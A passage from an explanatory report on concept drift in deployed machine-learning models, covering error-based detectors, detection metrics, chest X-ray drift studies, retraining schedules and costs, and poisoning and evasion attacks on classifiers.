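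### Tracking errors as labels arrive

The other family of detectors watches the model's errors, so it responds to concept drift but has to wait for labels. A well-known example is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), whose rule Bayram and colleagues set out in their survey. It works as follows:

1. After each new label, DDM updates the error rate p, the share of all i labelled cases so far that the model got wrong.
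2. It calculates the standard deviation of that rate, s = √(p(1 − p) ÷ i), which shrinks as cases accumulate.
3. Whenever p + s reaches a new low, DDM stores the two values as p_min and s_min.
4. It issues a warning if p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min, and declares drift if p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min.

Suppose the bank's email classifier has misclassified 1,000 of its first 10,000 emails, and p + s is at its lowest. Then p_min is 0.100 and s_min is 0.003, so DDM warns when p + s reaches 0.106 and declares drift when it reaches 0.109. If the error rate on new emails now doubles to 20%, the warning comes after about 310 more labelled emails and the drift alarm after about 640. At 10,000 emails a week, 640 emails arrive in about 11 hours. If staff take five days to correct a misrouted email, almost all of the delay in detecting the drift comes from waiting for labels.

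DDM detects changes more slowly after a long stable period, because p averages over the whole history. After 100,000 emails instead of 10,000, the same doubling of errors would take about 1,900 emails to detect. Bayram and colleagues describe a variant, RDDM, that periodically discards old cases to limit this problem. Another popular detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and checks whether the average error before and after any point in it differs by more than chance would explain.

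Error-based detectors can also raise an alarm when the model still recognises both classes as well as before. If fraud doubles, as in the earlier bank example, the error rate rises from 0.6% to 0.8% even though the classifier still catches 80% of frauds. Prati and de Faria instead monitor recall and specificity, the share of legitimate payments that the classifier does not flag. Neither depends on how common fraud is, and a detector that used them raised no excess false alarms when only the balance of classes changed.

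*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) compared both families on simulated data, using a classifier that predicted whether technology workers would seek mental health treatment. Over 20 steps, the researchers weakened the link between seeking treatment and how much a condition interfered with work, without changing the inputs. The classifier's precision fell from 78% to 69%. The input monitors either raised no alarms or raised scattered ones unrelated to the size of the drift.

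When labels arrived immediately, a detector set to fire on a five-point drop in precision did so at step 6, about ten days in. With a one-week delay, it fired at step 10. With a one-month delay, it never fired, but only because the simulation ended after about 33 days, before the labels from step 6 would have arrived at around step 24.

### Speed against false alarms

Three measures describe a drift detector's performance. The missed-detection rate is the share of drifts that the detector misses. Mean time to detection is the average delay in detecting the drifts it catches. Mean time between false alarms is the average time between alarms that match no drift.

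Suppose testers introduce drifts on days 20, 40, 60 and 80, and count any alarm within the next ten days as a detection. The detector raises alarms on days 10, 23, 35, 46, 55 and 63. It catches the first three drifts after three, six and three days, so its mean time to detection is four days. It misses the fourth, so its missed-detection rate is 25%. The alarms on days 10, 35 and 55 are false, and the average time between them is 22.5 days.

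If the testers accept alarms only within five days, the drift on day 40 counts as missed. The missed-detection rate doubles to 50%, but the mean time to detection improves to three days because it no longer includes the slowest detection. A detection time therefore means little without the missed-detection rate and the length of the acceptance window.

Lowering a detector's threshold makes it faster but also more likely to respond to random variation. In the email example, treating DDM's warning as an alarm would halve the number of emails needed but cause more false alarms. Singh's results show a similar trade-off between two detectors with 200 records a day. When the ages in the data gradually rose by five years, PSI took an average of 5.2 days to raise an alarm and the KS test took 7.4. Without drift, PSI raised false alarms on 1.6 days out of 30 and the KS test on 0.2.

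A slower detector doesn't always raise fewer false alarms, though. For a 20-year rise in age, the KS test took 2.0 days to detect the change, against 2.6 for PSI, and still had fewer false alarms. The KS test may raise more false alarms in other settings. One test a day at the 5% level should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and testing 14 independent features separately should produce at least one on about half of all days.

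### Why an oversensitive detector can look good

Researchers often judge a detector by the accuracy of the model it monitors, retraining the model after every alarm. In May 2026, Komorniczak tested whether that accuracy reflects the quality of detection. Komorniczak simulated a detector that raised alarms at random, with a set probability for each batch. Each data stream had 500 batches of 200 cases and between 3 and 25 sudden drifts, and a newly trained classifier replaced the old one after every alarm. Komorniczak then correlated accuracy with eight measures of detection, including the three above.

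Accuracy was most closely related to the missed-detection rate, falling as more drifts went unnoticed. But higher accuracy was also associated with more frequent false alarms and with alarms further from any real drift. An oversensitive detector can score well on accuracy because it rarely misses a drift and its false alarms only cause the model to train again on recent data. Accuracy doesn't account for the computation and labels this extra training requires. Komorniczak cites earlier work by Bifet (2017), in which retraining at fixed intervals produced better accuracy than every drift detector in the comparison.

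The result also depended on the data. Further experiments used all seven generators described earlier. In two of them, Sine and AGRAWAL, drift barely changed the classifier's performance, so accuracy was almost useless for judging detection. When drift was gradual, slower detection went with higher accuracy, perhaps because a model trained early in the transition learns a mixture of patterns that soon goes out of date.

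The random detector limits what these correlations can show. Raising more random alarms reduces missed drifts but increases false alarms, whereas a detector that responds to the data could reduce both. Komorniczak also cites evidence that frequent retraining can harm a model by making it forget useful older patterns. The study gives good reason not to judge an alarm by accuracy alone, but it does not rank detectors used in practice.

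### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) shows how the two kinds of monitoring can give different results on real data. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Ontario, Canada, and a classifier that checked for 14 kinds of abnormality. COVID-19 arrived in March 2020 and brought a pattern of lung damage that had been uncommon, while visits for other illnesses declined.

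The classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 abnormalities, stayed fairly stable through the first wave. A detector that combined a compressed version of each image with the classifier's outputs registered the change after a delay. It also registered the end of the wave.

Performance monitoring missed a change that was obvious to radiologists, but the study does not show that it missed any harm, because the classifier may have remained just as good at its original task. However, an average over 14 abnormalities can hide a problem with one of them, and scores for individual abnormalities were more sensitive to simulated drift. Software also generated the labels from the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such software too.

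The detector's sensitivity depended heavily on sample size. The researchers simulated drift by replacing a growing share of one sample with images of men. With 500 images in each sample, the detector never came close to raising an alarm, even when they replaced half. With 4,000, it raised one at 40%. A large hospital might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one could need months, and the labels may have arrived by then. Sensitivity also varied by patient group. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 set off the alarm, while for patients over 65 it took 30%.

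*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such alarms indicate harm. The study applied 30 alterations, such as blur and changes in brightness, to chest X-rays and ran the altered images through two classifiers. A detector that monitored the classifiers' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for one that monitored their outputs.

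The researchers then altered the internal representation in six ways that mathematically could not affect the outputs. The detector monitoring the internal representation raised an alarm every time, and the one monitoring the outputs never did. Changes in the outputs better predicted how much the classifiers' probability estimates would worsen, while changes in the internal representation better predicted losses in AUC and F1. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing what to monitor.

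### Buying a few labels early

Operators can sometimes pay experts to label a few recent cases instead of waiting. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents CDSeer, a detector that uses such labels. CDSeer groups recent cases into clusters, an expert labels one case from each, and CDSeer spreads those labels to similar cases. It then trains a second model on these labels and raises an alarm when that model and the deployed one start to disagree more often.

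The researchers compared CDSeer with two other detectors on router data from the telecommunications company Ericsson. The data contained two known concept drifts and no change in the inputs. In this table, precision is the share of alarms that matched a real drift, and recall is the share of drifts detected.

| Detector | Labels needed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy of the monitored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
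| Page–Hinkley test | 100% | 100% | 50% | 97.9% |
| ECHO | 48.1% | 14.3% | 100% | 94.6% |
| CDSeer | 0.6% | 71.4% | 100% | 96.8% |

CDSeer found both drifts with very few labels. Its precision was 57.1 percentage points higher than ECHO's, though the paper's abstract gives the difference as 57.1%. Two drifts are too few to estimate recall reliably. For three public datasets without known drift points, Pham and colleagues treated the Page–Hinkley test's alarms as the truth, so scores on those datasets partly measure agreement with another detector.

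The last column is further evidence against judging an alarm by the model's accuracy, because the Page–Hinkley test missed one of the two drifts, yet its model was the most accurate. CDSeer also depends on experts who can work out the right answer early. This is possible in fraud detection, where an investigator can phone the cardholder, but not in lending, where nobody can look up whether a new borrower will default next year.

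### Scoring the alarm separately from the model

A degradation-and-recovery test can produce both scores from one run if the testers use the correct labels immediately to draw the performance curve, but release them to the detector only after the delay that would apply in normal operation. Releasing them at once would make an error-based detector look much faster than it is.

Testers should score the alarm on its missed-detection rate, detection delay and frequency of false alarms, and report the acceptance window with these results. They can count false alarms on the undisturbed copy of the system, but it must run for a long time, since a two-week test can't distinguish one false alarm a month from one a year. Replaying a year of old records is faster. Some tests should also introduce harmless drift. Testers should report the resulting alarms separately, because these alarms correctly identify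 a change but may still waste a day of an engineer's time.

The model's score comes from the performance curve. To find out how much of the loss was due to a slow alarm, testers can repeat the run and start the repair when the drift begins. In the first bank example, the retrained model went live seven days after the alarm, so with an immediate alarm it might have gone live by about day 7. This comparison is optimistic because the bank would have had no examples of the new fraud to train on at day 0. If fraud labels take seven days to arrive, a better error-based detector could have cut the nine-day detection delay by at most two days.

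In a third run, the bank should ignore the alarm and retrain the model on a fixed schedule. If the model does just as well at a similar cost, the bank doesn't need the detector to decide when to retrain, though it may still want one to catch pipeline faults that retraining wouldn't fix.

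## What restores performance, and how long does it take?

Restoration time has four parts: detecting the drop in performance, collecting labels for the new data, retraining the model, and validating and rolling out the new version. Suppose these take the bank 4, 21, 1 and 4 days after thieves change their methods, so that performance returns on day 30. Halving the label delay would save 10.5 days, which is more than the other three parts take together, while halving the training time would save only half a day.

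The stages can overlap. If the bank gathers labels all the time, the 21 days start with the first new frauds instead of the alarm, and the repair is ready on day 26. A faster alarm would then not speed up retraining. It could still help the bank start a temporary measure sooner, or get some labels early by having investigators phone cardholders.

Validation also requires labels. To measure a recall of about 80% to within five points, the bank needs some 250 confirmed frauds, which means about 25,000 labelled payments if 1% are fraudulent. The bank can't also train the model on these payments, so validation reduces the data available for training. Engineers may then run the new model alongside the old one, or give it a small share of payments, before it takes over.

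Researchers have tried to shorten the wait by learning from new data that have no labels yet. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that leading methods of this kind did no better than training only on the late labels. Their method trains on the older labelled cases that most resemble the newest unlabelled ones, and it recovered the accuracy of a model whose labels arrived without delay. It should work best when only the distribution of inputs, P(X), has changed, since a model can't learn a new relation between inputs and answers from old labels.

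### Matching the repair to the cause

The right repair depends on what caused the fall, and a wrong diagnosis can make things worse.

| Repair | When it fits | Risk if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the pipeline | Recording or processing has changed, but the world has not | Engineers look for a fault that doesn't exist while the model goes further out of date |
| Roll back to an earlier model | A recent model update caused the fall | The earlier model learned from even older data |
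| Switch to a fallback, such as simple rules or human review | Errors are costly and the full repair will take time | Staff do extra work because of a harmless change |
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks cases well, but its probabilities or alarm threshold are off | New frauds that look legitimate still get low scores |
| Retrain on recent data | P(Y\|X) has changed and will stay changed | The model learns a pipeline fault or a passing event |
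| Learn incrementally from each new label | Change is gradual and labels arrive quickly | Wrong labels, including any that an attacker plants, affect the model at once |
| Use an ensemble, a group of models that vote | Old and new patterns coexist | Outdated members outvote the new ones |

The bank could fix the pipeline, roll back or switch to a fallback within days, because none of these needs new labels. Retraining in response to a pipeline fault can cause performance to drop a second time. If engineers retrain the bank's classifier after the switch from miles to kilometres, performance recovers. But when somebody later corrects the field, the new classifier treats 300 miles as 300 kilometres, and performance drops again.

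Recalibration adjusts a model's scores without changing how it ranks cases. Suppose fraud rises from 1% to 2% of payments, while fraudulent payments and legitimate ones each look the same as before. The bank can correct each predicted probability p by multiplying its odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by the change in the overall odds of fraud:

(0.02 ÷ 0.98) ÷ (0.01 ÷ 0.99) = 2.02

A payment with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. These become 0.505, or a risk of 34%. A new threshold might also have helped the intrusion detector described earlier, which still ranked attacks well but missed most of them.

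A fallback limits the damage while a slower repair is under way. In *The Silent Problem*, Bennett, Balusu and colleagues (2022) describe how the accuracy of Instacart's predictions of which groceries were in stock fell from 93% to 61% when shoppers' behaviour changed in March 2020. They suggest backup models as one way to prepare for such disruptions, but warn that operators should weigh the cost of redundancy against the likelihood and impact of a failure.

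The decision to keep a repair can also be automated. *An adaptive stabilization framework for resilient information systems* (Lysenko, Isaiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system that adjusts its own thresholds and builds a new model when its data change. The system accepts the new model only if it behaves similarly enough to the old one, and rolls back the whole update if a "stability index" has not improved.

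They report that the framework cut recovery time from 1,840 to 620 milliseconds after gradual drift, from 2,310 to 780 after sudden drift, and from 4,120 to 1,130 after adversarial manipulation. The new times are about a third of the old ones or slightly less, but they include only the time the software takes to become stable again. The framework would shorten the bank's 30-day timeline by at most three seconds.

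The paper has other problems. Its abstract claims up to 34% higher detection accuracy, but in the results, accuracy under drift rises from 87.5% to 96.1%, a relative improvement of about 10%. The abstract also mentions tests on the NSL-KDD dataset, but the paper gives no results for them. Requiring a new model to behave like the old one could also prevent the right repair, because after a large concept drift a good model should make different predictions from the old one.

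### Do larger changes take longer to repair?

An older experiment suggests they often don't. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) generated 100 data streams. Each case had five features with three possible values each, and each of the 243 possible combinations belonged to one of three classes. After 100,000 cases, they changed the class of a chosen share of the combinations, then tracked 13 learning algorithms for another 200,000 cases.

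Larger drifts always caused a larger immediate jump in error, but recovery followed three patterns:

- Two algorithms took longer to recover from larger drifts.
- Four algorithms, all based on decision trees, took equally long whatever the size.
- For the other seven, recovery time did not follow the size of the drift. One of them recovered much faster when every combination changed class than when half or three-quarters did.

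All seven algorithms in the last group either watch for drift or give more weight to the ensemble members that have been most accurate recently. Webb and colleagues did not investigate why a complete change could be easier. One plausible reason is that it triggers drift detection quickly and the algorithm restarts from scratch, while a partial change leaves a partly wrong model in use for longer.

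The researchers also ran tests that changed only P(X), how often each combination of input values occurs, and kept the class of every combination the same. Most of the tree-based algorithms then recovered better from larger shifts and ended up with fewer errors. The trees had never learned some rare combinations, and a large shift made some of these common enough to learn. In a longer test with 1,000 streams, the researchers compared a large shift with no shift. A million cases after the shift, the tree's error was lower with the shift in 126 streams, lower without it in 75, and tied in the rest.

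Webb and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their artificial task favours decision trees. Still, a system that recovers quickly from a severe drift may recover more slowly from a moderate one, so testers should test drifts of several sizes.

The same paper suggests refining the existing model after a small sudden drift and starting afresh after a large one. Aguiar and Cano (2023), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, show how much starting afresh can hurt a model when only part of the data has changed. They generated 2,760 streams in which the drift affected one class or several, and either part or all of each affected class. They compared three versions of a decision tree that learns from every labelled case. One had no drift detector, one replaced only the affected branch after an alarm, and one replaced the whole tree.

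| What drifted | No detector | Replace a branch | Replace the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of one class | 66.9% | 70.7% | 50.1% |
| All of one class | 68.2% | 71.6% | 52.6% |
| Part of several classes | 60.8% | 65.2% | 44.9% |
| All of several classes | 58.8% | 63.3% | 45.5% |

Replacing a branch raised average accuracy by about four points, while replacing the whole tree lowered it by 13 to 17 points. When there were several classes and all of them changed, a new tree helped at first, but the tree without a detector was more accurate by the end of the stream.

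False alarms probably explain much of that loss. Only 7.4% of the alarms from ADWIN, the detector in this comparison, matched a real drift, so most replacements discarded a tree that didn't need replacing. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against replacing a model after every alarm than against replacing it after a confirmed drift.

### Continuous updates or complete retraining?

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations to test how much the timing of retraining matters. The simulations varied the type of drift, the number of retrainings allowed, and the time it took to retrain and deploy the model. In some runs the model, a simple linear classifier, also learned from each labelled case as it arrived, while in others it changed only when retrained.

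For models that learned continuously, retraining made no practical difference. On generated data, accuracy after the drift was about 77% under every policy, including never retraining. For frozen models, the policy mattered a great deal:

| When the frozen model was retrained | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors passed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
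| After an ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule performed clearly better under sudden and gradual drift. It did worse under recurring drift, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) similarly reports that random forests updated or rebuilt at regular intervals, without a drift detector, were competitive on most datasets with algorithms designed for changing streams.

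The error-threshold policy did badly because it used up its retrainings too early. When retraining was fast, it retrained an average of 11.7 times before the sudden drift and never after it, and accuracy was 49.3%. When retraining was slow, each run blocked the next, which left some retrainings for later and raised accuracy to 71.7%. The threshold may also have been too strict. Dasari set it at 27% error, but frozen models on a fixed schedule averaged about 30% error after sudden drift, so even a reasonably well-maintained model could have kept triggering it.

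Slow deployment can also make a system miss scheduled retrainings. With 20 retrainings planned over 10,000 cases, one was due every 500 cases. When each took 520 cases to train and deploy, the system skipped every other one. An operator can avoid this by keeping the combined time for training and rollout shorter than the interval between retrainings.

The case for continuous learning rests on simulations with favourable conditions, since labels arrived immediately and the model was simple. If a fraud classifier's labels arrived 21 days late, it would still be 21 days behind even if it learned from every one. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain after Drift*, found that incremental updates could perform very poorly in neural networks after sudden drift. On motion-capture data, one network's mean squared error was 413 with incremental updates and 7 with full retraining.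 On car sensor data, a different type of network did slightly better with incremental updates, at 1.87 against 1.95 or more, so operators need to test both methods on their own model.

### How much new data to collect first

Retraining too soon after a drift gives a model too few examples to learn from, but waiting too long prolongs its outdated predictions. Fujiwara and colleagues compared retraining on 128, 512 and 2,048 new readings, and found that the best number varied widely. For one neural network, 512 was the best on data from a simulated chemical plant and the worst on motion capture data.

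Their method, CALIPER, estimates the right amount without training the full model. It predicts each new reading from earlier readings since the alarm, giving each of those a weight of w = exp(−θr), where r is its distance from the current reading. A larger θ puts more of the weight on close matches. CALIPER starts retraining when two conditions hold:

1. Enough similar readings exist. The effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², must reach a set minimum that rises with the number of variables. It equals 50 if 50 readings have equal weight, but is close to 1 if a single reading has nearly all of it.
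2. Increasing θ never increases the accumulated prediction error. This suggests that similar situations now lead to similar outcomes, so there is a stable pattern to learn.

CALIPER was usually the best or second-best option across four datasets. But it forecasts time series, where the next reading serves as the label and arrives almost immediately, so the bank can't use it to learn how many fraud labels it needs.

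Kozal and colleagues earlier proposed a simpler approach for models that learn in batches. They found that an ensemble needs about the same number of batches to recover whatever the batch size, so they cut the size to 30 cases after an alarm and then increased it by 10% with each batch until it returned to normal. With a normal batch of 1,000, the ensemble gets 16 updates from roughly the first 1,000 cases instead of one.

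Temporarily using smaller batches after sudden drift reduced the number of cases needed for recovery by around 50%. Doing so helped little with gradual drift, partly because the batches often returned to full size too early. The researchers don't recommend using small batches all the time, because they produce less accurate and less stable models once the data settle down.

The method needs fewer cases, but that may not save much time. In the bank's email example, a batch of 1,000 takes about 17 hours to fill and labels take five days to arrive, so smaller batches would save little time.

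### What adaptation can erase

A model retrained only on recent data loses what it had learned about conditions missing from those data. If the bank retrains its fraud classifier only on December's holiday shopping, the new version may do worse in January. Webb and colleagues give the example of Cyber Monday, a one-day online sale in the United States. A model that adapts to such a "blip" may be less accurate afterwards unless the old version is restored.

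A slow repair makes this worse. If a bank needs 30 days to replace a model, any disturbance shorter than that will end before the new model is ready, and the bank may then deploy a model built for conditions that no longer exist.

Keeping old models helps when patterns return. Engineers can bring back last December's classifier without waiting for labels, as long as they recognise the pattern and the thieves haven't changed their methods since. An ensemble can keep several such models, but a common design drops the least accurate ones to make room for new ones, so in December it could drop the models trained on ordinary months.

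In Dasari's recurring stream, the data alternated between only two patterns, yet the best policy for frozen models reached just 60% accuracy. Each retraining discarded the old model and fitted a new one to recent data, even when an earlier model had already learned the returning pattern. Storing one model for each pattern might have worked much better, though Dasari did not test this.

### What a repair costs

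Retraining too rarely leads to costly mistakes, and retraining too often wastes money. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, therefore look for the schedule with the lowest total cost, counting both retraining and the model's errors. A simple calculation shows the trade-off when drift is steady. Suppose each retraining costs C, and a model's extra errors cost a further a dollars a day for every day since its training data ended. If the bank retrains every T days, and each model is already L days out of date when it goes into service, then

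average daily cost = C ÷ T + a × (L + T ÷ 2)

The daily cost is lowest when T = √(2C ÷ a). With C = $5,000 and a = $10, the bank should retrain about every 32 days. If labels take 21 days, training one and validation four, L is 26 days and the total is about $576 a day. Halving the cost of retraining, and then retraining more often, would save $93 a day, while halving the label delay would save $105.

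In *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*, C. Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025) say that labelling costs more than training when models optimise software. Finding the right answer can mean running a program under many different settings. Their tool, Prom, is designed to pick out the predictions most likely to be wrong, so that people label only some of those.

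Prom sets aside part of the training data for comparison. It calculates a new case's credibility as the share of set-aside cases in the predicted class that are at least as unusual as the new one. If 3 out of 100 are, credibility is 0.03. Prom calculates credibility and a second score, for confidence, using four methods. It flags the prediction if both scores are too low under a majority of the methods. An operator can send flagged cases to a fallback, such as an expert or a slower search for the best setting.

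The researchers tested Prom on 13 models and five tasks. In one task, models trained on code from 2013 to 2020 looked for security flaws in code from 2021 to 2023, with an average accuracy of 13.5%. After people relabelled at most 5% of the cases Prom flagged and the researchers updated the models, average accuracy rose to 72.5%, about 95% of its original level. The updates took less than an hour, compared with several hours to a day for the original training.

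This shows that a small number of new labels can restore most of a model's performance, but it is weaker evidence for the value of choosing carefully which examples to label. The models were wrong on more than 86% of the newer code, so a random selection would also have consisted mostly of mistakes, and Wang and colleagues don't report how well random selection would have worked. In another task, relabelling a single program raised performance from 78% to 99% of the best possible, but the whole dataset contained just 17 programs.

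False alarms make retraining more expensive. A bank that retrained after every ADWIN alarm would retrain 13 or 14 times for each drift it caught, based on the precision Aguiar and Cano measured. At $5,000 per retraining, that would cost nearly $70,000. Dasari had a similar problem with a public dataset of 590,000 card transactions. The distributions of 190 of its 428 features had shifted, but performance did not consistently fall. Fraud was so rare that the error rate fluctuated widely, and in 51 of 54 trial configurations ADWIN used up the retraining budget on false alarms before the test drift began.

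## Can an attacker cause drift or exploit the recovery?

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use. They named data drift as one of three main risks, alongside an unreliable data supply chain and malicious changes to data. They regard drift as natural and expected, and advise operators to distinguish it from an attack by how quickly the data changes. Gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

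Adversarial drift is drift that someone causes deliberately to harm or mislead a model. An attacker can cause it through evasion, disguising inputs so that a trained model misjudges them, or through poisoning, planting misleading data for the model to learn from.

### Is abrupt change a sign of an attack?

The agencies' own examples of drift include abrupt changes with innocent causes. A data field can switch from miles to kilometres between one record and the next. After a merger, employees may suddenly start opening files they never used before, and a security system may mistake this for an intrusion. The agencies also list a new type of malware as drift, although it is the work of an attacker.

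An attacker can also cause drift slowly. According to *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a defence that waits to measure drift always lags behind an adversary who chooses when the change happens.

Even if abrupt changes are more likely than gradual ones to be attacks, most abrupt changes may still be innocent. Suppose 5 of every 100 changes in a bank's data are attacks, and 80% of attacks are abrupt but only 20% of innocent changes are. Of every 100 changes, 23 will be abrupt, including 4 attacks, and 77 will be gradual, including 1 attack. An abrupt change is about 13 times as likely as a gradual one to be an attack, but 19 of the 23 abrupt changes are innocent.

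The rule therefore helps operators decide what to investigate first. An abrupt change is also a good reason to pause automatic retraining while engineers check the pipeline, because the model shouldn't learn from a unit error or planted data. But a gradual change isn't necessarily harmless.

Drift alarms can't reliably identify attacks. In *Online AutoML* (2026), researchers poisoned data from networks of internet-connected devices and monitored a classifier with a standard error-based detector. Only a very small share of the alarms coincided with the poisoning.

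### Drift that depends on the deployed model

Ordinary drift would mostly happen whatever model the bank used. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, argued that adversarial drift depends on the deployed classifier, because attackers learn how it behaves and then change their own cases to get past it. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers do this in practice, often checking early versions of their programs against public detection services and revising them.

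This makes replaying old records less informative. If the bank tests a new classifier on last year's fraud, it learns how well the classifier detects fraud by thieves who were trying to evade the old one.

Sethi and Kantardzic also noticed a conflict between robustness and resilience. A classifier that uses every informative feature is harder to fool, but an attacker who does fool it will have matched legitimate cases on all of those features. Retraining then can't separate the attacks from the legitimate cases, so the more robust classifier may be harder to repair.

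Their solution was to divide the features between two classifiers. One gives the answers that users see, while the other stays hidden. An attacker who has learned to fool the visible classifier will probably not fool the hidden one as well, so the two start to disagree. The system tracks their disagreement with a running average:

Dₜ = λ × Dₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) × dₜ

dₜ is 1 if the classifiers disagree on case t and 0 if they agree. The weight λ is (N − 1) ÷ N, where N was 500 or 1,000 cases in the tests. The system flags a possible attack when D moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level. It requests labels only after flagging one, and retrains both classifiers if accuracy has clearly fallen.

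Sethi and Kantardzic simulated five rounds of attack and repair, in which the attacker studied each new classifier before attacking it. The table gives average accuracy over the five rounds. The "earlier detector" is their own method, which needs no labels and monitors for cases the classifier is unsure about.

| Dataset | Never updated | Earlier detector | Hidden classifier | All labels available at once |
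|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 55.1% | 54.9% | 90.5% | 94.8% |
| Mouse movements (people or bots) | 54.8% | 54.9% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Phishing websites | 50.7% | 62.4% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 52.9% | 73.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% |

Half of the cases were malicious, so a classifier that stopped none of them could still be 50% accurate. The earlier detector missed most of the attacks because the simulated attacker avoided uncertain cases. The hidden classifier used labels for only 5% of the cases and came close to the result obtained with labels for all of them.

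Attacks are usually much rarer than this, which makes it harder to find examples for retraining. In another test on artificial data, 10% of cases were malicious and experts could label only 10% of the cases collected after an alarm. F1 was 0.72 when they picked the cases to label at random, and 0.86 when they took up to half of them from cases on which the classifiers disagreed.

These results assume that labels are prompt and correct and that legitimate users' behaviour never changes. The design also depends on keeping the hidden features secret through every repair. The version in the table divided the features again at each repair, which could gradually reveal the hidden ones to a persistent attacker. Keeping the original division lowered accuracy by about two points on average.

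### Attacks on the recovery itself

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, described two ways in which planted data can turn adaptation against its owner:

- **Forcing needless adaptation.** During a stable period, false data imitate drift. The model learns a pattern that doesn't exist, and the operator pays for the retraining.
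- **Obstructing necessary adaptation.** During a real drift, false data contradict the genuine change, so the model adapts slowly or not at all.

Planted cases can also waste investigators' time and part of the bank's labelling budget, even if the investigators recognise every one as false. An attacker might also use up the retraining budget by setting off false alarms, which happened by accident in most of Dasari's trials with card transactions.

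Korycki and Krawczyk built a detector to resist such attacks. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent cases, and it signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction error changes. One safeguard limits how much extreme cases can affect its training, and another lets it ignore inputs that look corrupted.

They compared it with five established detectors on 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million cases, using the same type of decision tree as the classifier in every test. In one set of tests, they gave 5% to 25% of cases wrong labels. In another, they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns, each 250 cases long.

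The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks. Its classifier's accuracy did not fall sharply even when 25% of the labels were wrong. With enough false patterns, the classifiers using the other detectors did worse than random guessing. The new detector also ranked first when only 5% to 30% of the cases had labels.

The ranking is more trustworthy than the published scores. Korycki and Krawczyk define "relative loss of robustness" as (M₀ − Mₗ) ÷ M₀, where M₀ is performance on clean data and Mₗ is performance at attack level l. A lower score should therefore be better, but in their tables higher scores are better, and the new detector scores between 0.60 and 0.95 in the fully labeled tests. Their formula for combining the five attack levels also can't produce a score above 0.2, because it divides a weighted average by five.

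The attacks were also fairly simple. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish adversarial drift from noise because it is designed to do damage, yet their attacks assigned wrong labels at random. Neither type of attack changed in response to the detector.

### Do ageing models become easier to fool?

Models may become more vulnerable to evasion as natural drift makes them less accurate. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (May 2026), researchers tested seven types of classifier on Android apps from 2008 to 2020. They trained each classifier on one year's apps and tested it on apps from later years. They also made small changes to the test apps' recorded features and measured how often the classifiers were still right.

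Accuracy on the altered apps was 10 to 18 points lower on average than in tests from the same year as the training data. The drop tended to grow with the number of years between training and testing, with a correlation of 0.56 to 0.76 depending on the type of feature and whether the apps ran on real phones or in an emulator (software that imitates a phone).

Part of this drop is ordinary ageing, since accuracy on unaltered apps fell too. But in several settings, accuracy fell faster on the altered apps, especially for classifiers trained on the earliest years. The researchers report an association but don't claim that drift caused the extra vulnerability.

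Retraining had mixed effects. The table shows results for classifiers that used an app's declared features, such as the permissions it requests. Attack success is the share of correct predictions that the alterations reversed.

| Apps ran on | Training data | Accuracy, unaltered apps | Accuracy, altered apps | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% |
| Emulator | All years so far | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% |
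| Emulator | Last three years | 80.7% | 50.8% | 29.8% |
| Real phones | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% |
| Real phones | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| Real phones | Last three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 27.8% |

Retraining on all earlier years improved both kinds of accuracy, but attack success also rose. A test that measured only ordinary accuracy would have recorded a small improvement and missed the increase in successful attacks.

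The exact figures need some caution. By the study's definitions, the classifiers in the first row should still have labeled at least 63% of the altered apps correctly, but the table shows 50%. This may be because the columns average differently over the many pairs of years.

Attacks succeeded about 3% of the time or less against classifiers that used records of an app's behaviour. However, retraining on all earlier years lowered these classifiers' accuracy on unaltered apps from 74% to 61% in the emulator and from 78% to 69% on real phones. The researchers suggest that old examples can dilute what a model learns about recent apps.

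The study also shows how a weak attack can make a model look safe. One of its two attack methods never succeeded, mainly because the rules for valid data cancelled most of its changes. The researchers therefore don't count that result as evidence of robustness. They also altered only the recorded features and did not build working apps, so the success rates don't show how often real malware would evade detection.

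### Defences from 2025 and 2026

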